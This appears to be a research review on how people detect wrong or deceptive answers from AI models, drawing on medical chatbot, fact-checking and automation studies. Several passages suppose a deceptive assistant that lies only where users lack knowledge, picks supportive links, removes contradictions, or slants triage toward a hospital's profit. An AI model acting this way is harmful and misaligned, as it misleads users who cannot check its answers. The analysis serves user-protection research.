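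People may also defer less to advice if they form their own answer before hearing it. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the doctors in Xu's experiment deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion first.

Other researchers have asked experts and lay people to rate the same written answers. In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, physicians thought doctors' answers about inflammatory bowel disease were more accurate than ChatGPT's, while patients thought the opposite. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated answers by GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 real medical questions. The physicians saw clear differences between the models, whereas the lay people rated all three about equally well. However, the physicians rated criteria such as accuracy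 and potential harm, while the lay people rated criteria such as clarity and trustworthiness, so the lay ratings may reflect that all three models write clearly.

In *When AI speaks like a specialist*, specialists in bowel disease rated answers by humans and ChatGPT 4.32 out of 5 on average, while other clinicians rated them 3.95. If expertise only made people more suspicious, the specialists would have given lower ratings, so this is some evidence that knowledge also helps people recognise good answers. But *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), which compared expert reviews of chatbot answers, found that individual reviewers often missed factual errors that another expert later confirmed.

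None of these studies cleanly separates knowledge from caution. Xu's experiment could do so if half of the lay people first looked at 50 harmless moles and the other half only read a warning that the AI makes mistakes. If knowing how harmless moles vary helps, the first group should reject more of the wrong suggestions while still accepting the right ones.

### When the AI is usually right

Perhaps lay people are right to trust medical AI, since it now makes few mistakes. In *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, raters marked 17.3% of human experts' answers about weight-loss surgery as incorrect, compared with 5.4% of chatbots'. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, Brown (2025) tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on ten invented cases. Both models recognised all five emergencies among them, while the British National Health Service's online symptom checker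 underestimated one.

Xu's results also support this objection. The lay people would have done better if they had copied the AI every time. If the gains and losses stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, advice with an LLM's explanation would help them on average as long as the AI was right more than about 61% of the time. Performance varies between models and tasks, and *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (Harada, 2026) found that one commercial model persistently underrated the urgency of warning signs in invented cases written in Japanese. But for most questions, trusting a good model is probably sensible.

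High accuracy doesn't help people recognise wrong answers, though, and it makes their suspicions less likely to be right. Denecke and Gabarron's participants rejected 58% of the bad answers and 14% of the good ones. The table applies those rates to 1,000 answers from more accurate chatbots.

| Share of answers that are bad | Bad answers rejected | Good answers rejected | Chance that a rejected answer is bad |
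|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 (as in the survey) | 193 | 90 | 68% |
| 1 in 10 | 58 | 122 | 32% |
| 1 in 100 | 6 | 134 | 4% |

If a chatbot gave one wrong answer in a hundred, people who rejected every answer that felt off would reject about 23 good answers for every bad one they caught, and would still miss 4 in 10 of the bad ones. A sensible user would learn to ignore the feeling. The real figures could easily be worse, because a good model's rare mistakes probably look more ordinary than the claim that heartburn is never dangerous.

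A deliberately slanted answer could be even harder to notice. For example, a hospital group might run a chatbot for emergency patients and earn more when they stay overnight. If the chatbot recommended admission for 48% of patients, where a neutral one would recommend it for 42%, a quarter of emergency clinicians would still admit patients at least as often. A doctor reviewing a single case might find nothing wrong, and an accuracy test could miss the slant if it accepted either decision in borderline cases. None of the experiments above tested this kind of slant. Their wrong answers were either mistakes or planted by researchers, and nobody stood to gain when people believed them.

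### What too much doubt costs

Telling people to trust chatbots less would also lead them to reject good advice. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, one correct answer for someone with chest pain was that it could be a heart attack and they should call the emergency services at once, but 12% of participants disagreed that this was accurate. For one correct answer about a child with a high fever, 30% disagreed.

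Doubts about AI advice can also hurt doctors' performance. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), physicians who used a GPT-5.4 assistant left out many of its good recommendations and did worse than the best models did alone. If they had added all of the assistant's suggestions to their own plans, they would have scored higher than either they or the assistant did. In an earlier randomized trial that *AI Consilium* (2026) describes, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself.

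Patients may do better to decide what to check by how much harm a wrong answer could do, which they can often judge without medical training. This is close to Kubsch's calibrated vigilance, except that it depends on the stakes as well as on how reliable the answer seems. Denecke and Gabarron's participants may have done something like it. Only 42% rejected the bad advice about chest pain, compared with 58% for the rash and 77% for heartburn, yet in all three cases about 88% said they would seek a second opinion. (The researchers suggest that bad advice is easier to detect when a symptom is widely known to be dangerous, but these figures point the other way.)

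Getting a second opinion is harder than saying one would, and the second doctor may disagree only because doctors' judgments vary. But someone with chest pain can see, without knowing which opinion is right, that spending an unnecessary afternoon in hospital is a less serious mistake than staying home during an emergency.

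## Children who check more after hearing obvious mistakes

A patient who can't judge a chatbot's medical advice may still catch the chatbot making a mistake about her job or her home town. That could make her more careful about the medical advice, even though she doesn't know what a normal medical answer looks like. Orticio, Meyer and Kidd (2024) found that young children respond to mistakes in much this way in *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims*.

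### Zebras and zorpies

In the first experiment, 60 children aged four to six used a tablet to judge 12 statements about animals in an electronic book. Half the children heard only true statements, such as "Zebras have black and white stripes". For the other half, four of the 12 were false, such as "Zebras have red and green stripes". Every statement came with a correct picture, and the children judged most of the statements correctly.

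The next chapter claimed that all aliens called zorpies have exactly three eyes under their glasses. The screen showed 20 zorpies in dark glasses. Each child had to remove one zorpie's glasses, and could then accept the claim, reject it or look at another zorpie. All 20 had three eyes.

Children who had heard only true statements looked at 2.17 zorpies on average, while those who had heard some false statements looked at 6.63. The first look was compulsory, so the first group chose to check only about one more zorpie on average. Unlike the children with the dolls, these children had no prior belief that the claim could contradict.

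The averages make the typical difference between the groups look larger than it was. The researchers' statistical test estimated it at one zorpie. In the second group, some children looked at all or nearly all of the zorpies, while the others looked at eight at most. The researchers lowered every count above eight to eight and repeated the test, which gave the same result. But the test uses only the order of the counts, so changing the highest ones could hardly have affected it. The false statements apparently made some children check much more and many others only slightly more.

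In the second experiment, 62 children aged four to seven heard statements about animals, of which 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% were false, depending on the child's group. The statements now looked like search results, and a different voice read each one. The more false statements children had heard, the more zorpies they checked (*p* = .041), and the effect was stronger in older children. Because the voices differed, the children can't simply have been judging one speaker. They may have distrusted the search engine, the tablet or the experimenter.

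The researchers preregistered neither experiment, and the second had only 12 or 13 children in each group. Habit could also explain part of the first result, because children who heard only true statements had pressed the "right" button repeatedly before they met the zorpies.

### What the extra checks would find

The claim about zorpies was true, so the extra checks uncovered nothing. To see whether this checking would have exposed a false claim, Orticio and colleagues simulated experiments in which some zorpies did not have three eyes. They assumed each child would check as many zorpies as in the real experiment.

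If 4 of the 20 zorpies (20%) contradict the claim, a child who checks two has a 16/20 × 15/19, or 63%, chance of missing all four and a 37% chance of finding at least one. A child who checks seven has a 16/20 × 15/19 × … × 10/14, or 15%, chance of missing all four and an 85% chance of finding at least one.

A group that averages about seven looks will do worse than this if some children look much more than others. For example, if a quarter of the children looked at all 20 zorpies and the rest at only two, the average would be 6.5, but only 53% would find a contradiction. The simulation allows for this by using each child's own count. The children who had heard false statements still did better, whether 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the zorpies contradicted the claim.

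Few real claims are this easy to check. The zorpies were all on the screen, and each look took one tap and gave a clear answer.

### Trust carries over too

The children could judge statements about zebras but not about zorpies, and hearing false statements about zebras made them more suspicious of what they were told about zorpies. In the worked model, the false statements would raise a listener's starting suspicion. A person with no benchmark for a claim can therefore still have some protection if they have a benchmark for something else the source has said.

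Trust can carry over in the same way. If an AI assistant is right whenever its users can test it, they may stop checking it on subjects where they can't. A deceptive assistant could exploit this by giving false answers only on subjects its users know little about.

An experiment with adults shows how a good record can make a false answer persuasive. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer 30 questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discuss five of them with an LLM. In the first four conversations, the LLM argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the student, and students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth, it argued for the right answer with some students and the wrong one with others. When it argued for a wrong answer after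 being right four times, it moved students' confidence about 46 points towards that answer, about the same as its average effect after four right answers.

In the experiments that gave feedback, participants followed a previously helpful LLM 67% of the time and a previously unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so participants had learned nothing useful from the LLM's record. They had little chance of recognizing its errors by themselves, since other students who tried the questions got only 47% right, no better than guessing between two options. The children needed no feedback because they could see what a zebra looked like.

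People probably have to notice an error before it can make them more careful. In *Critical or Compliant?*, a 2025 study of flawed reasoning by AI models, people who missed an error trusted the model almost as much as they did when its reasoning was sound.

Adults seem to carry over only part of what they learn about an AI system from one task to the next. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use one simulated AI system for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. If a person's estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Some of that link may exist because some people are more optimistic about AI in general. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018), people who watched a robot succeed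 or fail changed their trust in it for different tasks, but less than for similar ones.

If a chatbot's errors come from incompetence, it makes sense to be only somewhat more suspicious of its answers on other subjects, since a chatbot that is bad at arithmetic may be excellent at grammar. Dishonesty is more likely to extend to other subjects. But people who spot a false answer often can't tell whether it was a mistake or a lie, so they don't know how much to distrust the chatbot on other subjects.

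### Being told about failures and experiencing them

Engineers have long worried that people who supervise reliable machines stop checking them. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that raised an alarm when something broke and then diagnosed the fault. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For about half of them, it also missed two of ten faults during training, and the researchers made sure those students learned of the misses.

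In the test that followed, the aid worked properly for nine faults. It then missed two of the next four and misdiagnosed the last fault in the test.

| | Students who were only warned | Students who had also experienced missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Acted on the false diagnosis | about three quarters | about three quarters |

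The percentages are rough because there were only 23 students, but the gap in the first row is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance. The warned students did much better the second time, presumably because they had now experienced a failure themselves.

The missed alarms in training didn't make students warier of the aid's diagnoses. In an earlier experiment by the same group, false diagnoses made trainees check later diagnoses more carefully, but didn't make them watch for missed alarms. Suspicion spread less here than it had from zebras to zorpies, perhaps because the engineering students understood that raising an alarm and diagnosing a fault are different tasks. Practice at spotting invented references might therefore do little to help a user of an AI assistant notice biased product recommendations.

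Checking didn't always help either. A fifth of the students who acted on the false diagnosis had first looked at all the information they needed to recognize that it was wrong.

According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of such studies, both experts and beginners tend to follow faulty automated advice, and this tendency "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The results for diagnoses fit that conclusion, but those for alarms suggest that experiencing a particular kind of failure can at least reduce the tendency.

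### Better judgement or more distrust

An exercise that makes people reject more false claims may also make them reject more true ones. This is the standard criticism of "inoculation" against misinformation, which shows people weakened or refuted misleading arguments so that they will resist such arguments later. Orticio and colleagues cite a reanalysis of inoculation games which found that players became more inclined to call any news false, but no better at telling true from false.

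The two effects are easy to confuse. Suppose a reader's impressions of how false headlines seem follow two bell curves, one for true headlines and one for false, whose centres are one standard deviation apart. If she calls only the most dubious headlines false, she might reject 15% of the false ones and 2% of the true ones. If she then lowers her threshold for calling a headline false to halfway between the two centres, she will reject 69% of the false ones and 31% of the true ones. The gap has grown from 13 to 38 percentage points, although she is no better at telling true headlines from false ones. For this reason, the psychologist Philip Higham and his colleagues warn against measuring discernment by the difference between people's average ratings of true and false items.

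Supporters of inoculation have replied with an analysis that separates better discernment from general distrust. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026), in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that inoculation games and videos did improve people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable news. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, quotes their conclusion that inoculation doesn't make people more distrustful in general. The dispute isn't settled, and two of the researchers, Stephan Lewandowsky and Sander van der Linden, are prominent advocates of inoculation.

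Warnings about AI raise the same question. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), Nahar, Seo and colleagues had 419 Americans rate genuine and partly invented answers by GPT-3.5. Warning them that answers might be inaccurate lowered their ratings of the partly invented answers without significantly lowering their ratings of the genuine ones. This looks like better judgement, but the effect was small, and the researchers compared average ratings, the method Higham criticizes.

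Longer warnings don't necessarily help people decide when to trust an answer. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) showed some of their 500 participants detailed explanations of the risks of using LLMs for health information. These participants' trust was nearly half a standard deviation lower than that of people who saw a standard disclaimer, but they were no more confident about when to rely on an LLM. The experiment did not test whether participants could tell good answers from bad ones.

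A warning about motives may be better targeted. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), telling people that AI models may have motives to persuade or manipulate them roughly halved the models' political influence, without significantly reducing trust in AI generally. But the warning may also have made people harder to persuade with accurate arguments, a possibility the researchers say future work should examine.

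Even the feedback that Jones and colleagues gave seems to have taught people more about which LLM to trust than about which claims to believe. Arguing for a true answer made the LLMs more persuasive only when participants were already very confident in their own answers. People who know that an adviser is always wrong can protect themselves from it, but an assistant that is usually right and occasionally deceptive is harder to guard against.

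The children's extra suspicion did little harm because they could check the claim. A child who doubts a true claim about zorpies and lifts a few pairs of glasses will usually come to believe it. Still, of the 12 children who had heard 80% false statements, three rejected the claim even though every zorpie they had seen supported it. A patient who doubts correct advice and has no way to check it may ignore it.

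A warning might therefore work better if it came with a way to check. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), users preferred phrases such as "double-check for accuracy" to "AI can make mistakes", although they might not follow such advice.

### Planting errors on purpose

If noticing errors makes people more careful, a developer might consider planting an occasional obvious one in an assistant's answers. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) describes something similar in classroom workshops where 115 students built their own chatbots. When a student's instructions to a chatbot were vague or incoherent, software rewrote its replies to make them false but still fluent. The students couldn't turn this off, and nothing on the screen showed that it was happening.

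Students reported greater awareness of AI errors after the workshops, but they had also had lessons on the subject, and there was no comparison group without planted errors. The hidden software that planted the errors may also have misled students about how chatbots work. One student, whose chatbot had "started hallucinating a lot", told it to double-check its information and thought this "helped a lot". The instruction may have improved the answers, but the software also stopped planting errors once a student's instructions were good enough, so the improvement may have come from the software instead.

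Planting errors in an ordinary assistant would be harder to justify. The developer would be causing false beliefs to serve its own goal of making users more careful, which is deception in the sense used here even if the motive is kind. Users who missed an error would be misinformed and no more careful than before. To avoid this, the assistant would have to guess what each user knows. If it planted one error for each of a million users and 1% acted on theirs, 10,000 people would have acted on false information.

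Planted errors would also make a good assistant look worse than it is, which would discourage people from using it when it could help them. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, with one, three or five failures. Participants could then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram and win 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. This was a fairly weak reaction, since a fall in the success rate from 90% to 50% would reduce the expected prize from 45 to 25 cents.

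A planted error would be easiest to justify if it were harmless, obvious and corrected immediately. A developer could also ask users beforehand whether they want occasional tests. Jones and colleagues similarly told participants that their study involved some deception, which they would explain fully afterwards. With users' permission and an immediate correction, the planted error becomes a training exercise at an unannounced time, and most of the ethical objection disappears.

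A fully labelled exercise avoids the objection. Orticio suggests putting something like the zorpie game on children's websites, according to Scientific American's *Four-Year-Olds Respond to Misinformation by Exercising Instinctive Skepticism Muscles*. In the same article, the psychologist Judith Danovitch, who wasn't involved in the research, points out that nobody yet knows whether the effect lasts or extends to other areas. In Ozturk and colleagues' workshops, the youngest children examined and corrected AI-generated mistakes as a class activity, and some older students built chatbots designed to give wrong answers.

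Adults might dismiss errors in an exercise as part of the game and irrelevant to the assistant they use every day. A developer could reduce this problem by using mistakes the same assistant had recently made in several subjects and giving feedback after each one. To test this, researchers could wait a month, then give trained and untrained users a mix of true and false answers on an unfamiliar subject, with sources one click away. They should record how often users check and reject the true answers as well as the false ones. Otherwise, an exercise that only made people more distrustful would look like a success.

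## Explanations, sources and contradictions in AI answers

In an experiment, researchers can put a source one click away and encourage people to use it, but in ordinary conversations with chatbots, users decide whether to question an answer, and mostly they don't. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examines 489,283 exchanges, each made up of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. Some came from publicly shared conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, and the rest from ChatGPT users who had agreed to let researchers collect their conversations.

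A language model sorted the users' messages into those that asked for evidence or confirmation ("What is your source?"), those that disputed the answer or offered a correction, and those that carried on without doing either. Among messages that responded to a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% questioned or disputed the answer. The true figure could be higher, because a person who reviewed a sample agreed with about nine in ten of the labels for questioning and disputing, but with only 81% of the labels for carrying on. If all the messages wrongly labelled as carrying on were really questions or objections, the rate would be nearer 40%.

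The records also leave out what users did outside the chat. Someone who looked the answer up in another tab, found it was right and typed her next question is counted as having accepted it without checking. If she found it was wrong and gave up on the chatbot, she isn't counted, because she sent no next message. The study therefore can't show how often people check answers or stop using the chatbot. Some of the questioning it did find is also weak protection, since a user who asks the chatbot "Are you sure?" is still relying on the source she doubts.

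### Mentioning a source and providing one

Suppose a chatbot writes, "According to the agency's official notice, applications close Friday." Biswas and Lin distinguish signs of support like this from support the user can inspect, such as a link to the notice. A deceptive assistant could write the sentence as easily as an honest one. It gives the user the impression that a benchmark exists, but she can't check the deadline against it.

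Appeals to research, experts or other authorities appeared in 31.9% of the answers, but only 1.5% came with a link or other source that the user could open. The real gap is probably smaller, because a third of the roughly 20 supposed appeals that a reviewer checked were something else, and the saved records may omit sources that users saw on screen. But Perplexity's records include a place for sources, and it was empty for about 40% of its answers with citation-like wording.

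The odds that a user would dispute an answer rather than accept it were 80% higher if the answer contained a link, but only 7% higher if it appealed to an authority. Links may give users something to find fault with, or chatbots may supply them more often when a user already sounds doubtful. Confident wording made little difference. In general, the features of an answer did not predict well whether the user would question it.

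Most of the questioning took place in a minority of conversations. In the top tenth of longer conversations, users questioned at least 70% of the answers. These made up 14% of conversations about technical problems but only 5% of those about writing. That fits the idea that people object when they have a benchmark, because a user whose program still crashes can tell that the advice was wrong. But people may also care less about errors in a draft they are going to edit anyway.

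Children who had heard obvious mistakes checked later claims more, but it is unclear whether disputing one AI answer makes users warier of the next. Users who had just questioned an answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next one, mostly because some conversations involve a lot of questioning throughout. In comparisons within the same conversation, the estimated effect ranged from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 8.

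### What explanations and links do

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, knew which answers were right, so unlike Biswas and Lin, they could tell whether users questioned the wrong ones. They first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong 13 times, and participants went along with it in 9 of those cases. They then tried the questions again with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why it might be wrong, and ended up with the same answer in 44 of 47 cases.

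Sources seemed to help more. Across both rounds, participants gave the right answer 11 times when ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in 7 of those cases they had checked sources. One puzzle involved doubling grains of rice on each square of a Go board. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and a participant who had believed its answer discovered the mistake by checking.

In the main experiment, 308 American adults each answered eight questions with the help of "Theta", an invented AI system. The researchers had taken the questions from books of surprising facts and kept 12 that fewer than half of pilot participants got right. Half of the answers Theta gave each participant were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves.

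| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Would be correct overall if Theta were right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 63% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 72% |
| Links | 73% | 68% | 69% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% | 74% |

When Theta's answers came without explanations or links, people agreed with it more often when it was wrong. This was probably because of the choice of questions. The true answers were surprising and the false ones fitted better with what people already believed, so comparing an answer with their own beliefs misled them. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, whereas links increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

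If the same rates held for a more accurate system (last column), however, people would do best with both links and explanations, because explanations persuade them of surprising truths. At these rates, adding explanations to links helps overall once the system is right more than about 57% of the time. But it also leads people to catch fewer errors. When Theta was wrong, 32% of participants who had only links still gave the right answer, compared with 23% of those who also had an explanation. That loss matters more if the assistant is deceptive, since its errors may occur where they do the most harm.

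Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people gave the right answer 37% of the time if they had opened a link and 24% if they hadn't. But they opened links about equally often whether Theta was right or wrong. Like the lay readers who judged medical answers, they were sometimes willing to check but couldn't tell which answers needed checking.

Even people who didn't open the links did slightly better than people who had none (24% against 20%), perhaps because some of them read the addresses. One wrong answer denied that our eyes have more than a million moving parts, but the address of a page listed below it included the words "over 2 million working parts". The links in this experiment led to real and mostly accurate pages. A deceptive assistant could choose pages that support its claim, or count on most people not opening them.

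### Contradictions inside an answer

One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta wrongly answered yes, explaining that Brazil is the continent's largest and most populous country, with over 213 million people out of a total of around 430 million. To someone who doesn't know these figures, this looks much better than a bare "yes", because Theta seems to have looked them up. But 213 million is only about half of 430 million, and one participant wanted to reply, "213 isn't two thirds of 430."

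Two other wrong answers also contained contradictions. According to one, skin has a higher percentage of water than the lungs, but it gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for the lungs. According to the other, the platypus is the only mammal that doesn't give birth to live young, but the explanation mentioned that echidnas lay eggs.

Participants agreed with wrong answers 73% of the time when there was no explanation, 83% when the explanation was consistent and 70% when it contained a contradiction. A contradiction therefore cancelled the explanation's persuasive effect, but participants still usually agreed with answers they could have refuted from the text itself.

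This comparison is less secure than the one between explanations and links. Kim and colleagues found the contradictions in the answers to three of the 12 questions rather than planting them, so people may have doubted those answers for other reasons. A better test would show people the same wrong answer with or without the contradictory figure. None of the right answers contained a contradiction, so it's also unclear how often people would reject a right answer because its explanation contained one.

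Contradictions should still help people who have no benchmark. Clara's quote of 140 euros was weak evidence of deception if honest prices in her town varied widely. But suppose her bill lists 60 euros for parts and 50 for labour, and the total is 140. She can see that something is wrong without knowing anything about local prices, because legitimate variation can't make 60 and 50 add up to 140. She doesn't know which figure is wrong, or whether the garage is dishonest or just careless, but she knows to ask why the figures don't add up.

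A user learns much less from finding no contradiction than from finding one. Suppose 10% of an assistant's answers are wrong, and a quarter of the wrong answers contain a contradiction, as Theta's did, as do 1% of the right ones. If Clara finds a contradiction, the chance that the answer is wrong rises from 10% to about 74%, but if she finds none, it falls only to about 8%.

A deceptive assistant can also avoid contradictions. If the answer about Brazil had put South America's population at 300 million, 213 million would have been 71% of it, and a reader would have needed outside knowledge to spot the error. Leaving out the continent's total would also have avoided the contradiction. Theta also wrongly answered that everyone is born with fingerprints. Its explanation described how fingerprints form in the womb but omitted a rare genetic condition that leaves some people without any.

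Kim and colleagues obtained the wrong answers by asking ChatGPT to explain why each one was correct. Nine of the 12 explanations were consistent, even though this was a 2024 model and the prompt didn't ask for consistency. An assistant that set out to deceive could reread its draft and remove any contradictions, so looking for them probably catches more careless errors than deliberate deception. The researchers suggest that software could highlight contradictions automatically, which would help people who overlook them. Users would still miss a consistent falsehood unless they also compared several separate answers.

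### Giving a verdict or guiding the user

An assistant could also help people check claims for themselves, and perhaps teach them to do it without help. *Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 961 Americans and a fact-checking chatbot of the same name. One group got a verdict and supporting evidence from the chatbot. A second group got guidance from it as they chose what to examine, such as the source's reputation or the arguments on each side, and gave their own views along the way. A third group checked claims without the chatbot, using any websites or tools they liked, and a control group read unrelated news.

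The claims included a true report that the language app Duolingo had apologized for calling J.K. Rowling "mean" in a German lesson and a false one that insecticide-treated mosquito nets are harmful. Ten days later, participants judged five new claims without Althea.

| Group | Accuracy straight after the task | Accuracy on new claims ten days later | Returned after ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict from Althea | 84.0% | 60.8% | 70.6% |
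| Guidance from Althea | 83.5% | 58.7% | 74.5% |
| Own search | 73.2% | 77.1% | 45.8% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% | 67.3% |

Verdicts and guidance worked equally well at first, but neither left people better at judging new claims than the control group. Even on the claims they had already examined with Althea, their accuracy fell from about 85% to 58% once they no longer had its help. Their confidence fell too.

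The two versions of Althea may have produced the same results because guided mode could still reveal the answer. A user could ask whether anyone had already fact-checked the claim, and Althea would show the fact-checkers' rating. One participant did this with the Duolingo claim and learned that the rating was "True". The experiment is therefore a weak test of guidance that withholds the answer.

The people who searched for themselves did far better on the new claims, but this comparison is uncertain because Churina and colleagues recruited them later instead of randomly assigning people to all four groups at once, and fewer than half returned. Those who returned had scored 75.8% in the first session, so they had maintained their accuracy without clearly improving it. For the advantage to disappear, the people who dropped out would have had to average less than about 43% to 48% on the new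 claims, a steep fall from the 71% they scored in the first session.

Another possibility is that people the researchers told to search simply searched again in the follow-up. Churina and colleagues describe the follow-up as unaided, but they didn't record which sources this group consulted. If so, the exercise taught people to look things up, which would still be useful. But in an earlier study that Churina and colleagues cite, asking people to search online to evaluate a claim could increase their belief in false claims.

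The disappointing results for AI help fit an earlier month-long study by Rani and colleagues, which Churina and colleagues also describe. Talking to an AI system about news stories immediately improved people's accuracy, but four weeks later their accuracy without AI had fallen significantly. Only 67 people completed the study.

Nobody in the Althea experiment faced a deceptive assistant. When the researchers later examined Althea's verdicts on ten of the claims, all ten were correct. A correct verdict helps the user judge one claim but doesn't help her recognize the next false one, and a deceptive assistant's verdict may be false. Guidance might not protect her either, because the assistant would still choose much of the evidence. She would be safer searching for herself, even though people who did so were less accurate at first than those with an honest assistant.

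### Whether polished writing is the real problem

Perhaps people miss false answers from AI systems because the writing itself lowers their vigilance, as Maynard (2026) suggests in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*. This explanation has little to do with the normal range. A person who talks fluently about tax law has usually studied it, and one who patiently answers a stranger's questions is giving up time to do so. Fluency and helpfulness are therefore some evidence that a person is competent and well-meaning. An LLM can easily produce both, whether or not its answer is right.

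Maynard calls a chatbot's fluency and helpfulness "honest non-signals". The chatbot really is fluent and helpful, but these qualities are not evidence of knowledge or goodwill, as they would be in a person. He distinguishes them from advertising slogans, which people have learned to discount because they know that a slogan is easy to write and that the advertiser wants a sale. A chatbot's answer, by contrast, looks like the result of effort, and the chatbot has no obvious stake in it. People may even ask the chatbot whether an argument is any good instead of evaluating it themselves.

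Kubsch makes a related point in reply to Mercier. He agrees that people are hard to deceive in human conversation, but says this is because fluent, confident speakers damage their reputations over time if they turn out to be wrong. An AI system's fluency and confidence don't carry that risk.

Some evidence supports Maynard's hypothesis. He cites a 2015 experiment in which statements that were easier to process seemed truer even to people who knew they were false. Ignorance of the normal range can't explain that result. Theta's explanations also made people more likely to agree with the answer, whether it was right or wrong. But the contradictory explanations persuaded fewer people than the consistent ones, although nothing suggests they were less fluent, so readers were paying some attention to the content.

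People can also miss false claims that involve no fluent language, such as a bogus surcharge on a taxi meter, which is just a number. The children with the dolls tested the claim less often when the woman had a foreign accent, which if anything should have made her harder to understand. These cases don't refute Maynard's hypothesis, which is about AI systems, but they suggest that a false claim doesn't need fluent language to go unchecked.

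It would be hard to separate the two explanations by comparing experts with novices. Maynard expects people to be less vulnerable on subjects they know well, and when they compare an AI system's answer with other sources. The normal-range explanation predicts the same. (He also speculates that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable in some ways, because they use AI more and trust themselves to notice when something is wrong.)

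A better experiment would separately vary what participants know about prices and how polished the AI's answer is. Half of the participants would first see 20 honest prices for a car repair, and the other half would see 20 prices for something unrelated. Participants could then ask an AI assistant what the repair should cost and get an inflated figure, either in a warm, fluent paragraph or in clumsy notes containing the same facts. Afterward, everyone could pay a few cents to open a reliable price list.

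| | Prediction if only the unknown range matters | Prediction if only polish matters |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing honest prices first | More people check the inflated figure | No effect |
| Fluent wording | No effect | Fewer people check, whether or not they have seen the prices |

If both explanations are partly right, people who get the fluent answer without having seen the prices should check least. With about 770 participants, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in checking from 40% to 50% due to either cause. Some participants should get an honest figure, to separate better judgement from general suspicion. Others should be told that a human mechanic wrote the same text. If fluent wording reduced checking as much for the mechanic, the cause would be ordinary fluency and not a problem specific to AI.

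Maynard wrote in January 2026 that nobody had yet tested his hypothesis directly. The result of such a test would affect what developers should do. If the unknown range is the main problem, an assistant could show users what similar repairs usually cost, ideally from a source it doesn't control. If polish is the main problem, developers might have to make answers plainer or more openly uncertain, which could make the assistant less pleasant to use. Hedging alone may not achieve much. In the conversations Biswas and Lin studied, users' odds of asking for evidence or confirmation were only 10% higher after an answer that expressed uncertainty.

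## Showing users several answers and separating disagreement from mistakes

If people miss false answers because they don't know how much legitimate answers normally vary, the most direct remedy is to show them more of that variation. A chatbot could answer the same question several times, since its answers often vary anyway. Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) tested how readers respond to several AI-written answers, some of which conflicted, in *One vs. Many*.

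### One passage, two or three

The 252 participants, from the United States and the United Kingdom, were asked which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. In a pilot study, only about 20% of people answered correctly. Participants first gave their own answer, then read one, two or three short passages from an AI assistant called "Infomigo". Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others wrongly named Germany, with similar supporting details about universities and research institutions. Participants couldn't look anything up. Afterwards they answered three questions about the content and rated how capable the AI was.

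Conflict between passages lowered the AI's rating by about 0.16 standard deviations and raised comprehension by about 0.13. The evidence for the comprehension gain is weaker, because average scores were similar whether the passages agreed or conflicted, and the gain appeared only after the researchers adjusted for factors such as how many passages were correct and which came first. It also appeared only among people who read two passages. Many of those who read three seem to have followed the majority, including one who was confident "because Germany came out twice".

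The researchers also counted how many people dropped their own answer for the one that most of the passages gave.

| What participants read | Switched from a wrong answer to the right one | Switched from the right answer to a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| One passage | 11 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Two or three passages that agreed | 25 of 26 | 15 of 16 |
| Three passages, one of which disagreed | 27 of 38 | 11 of 16 |

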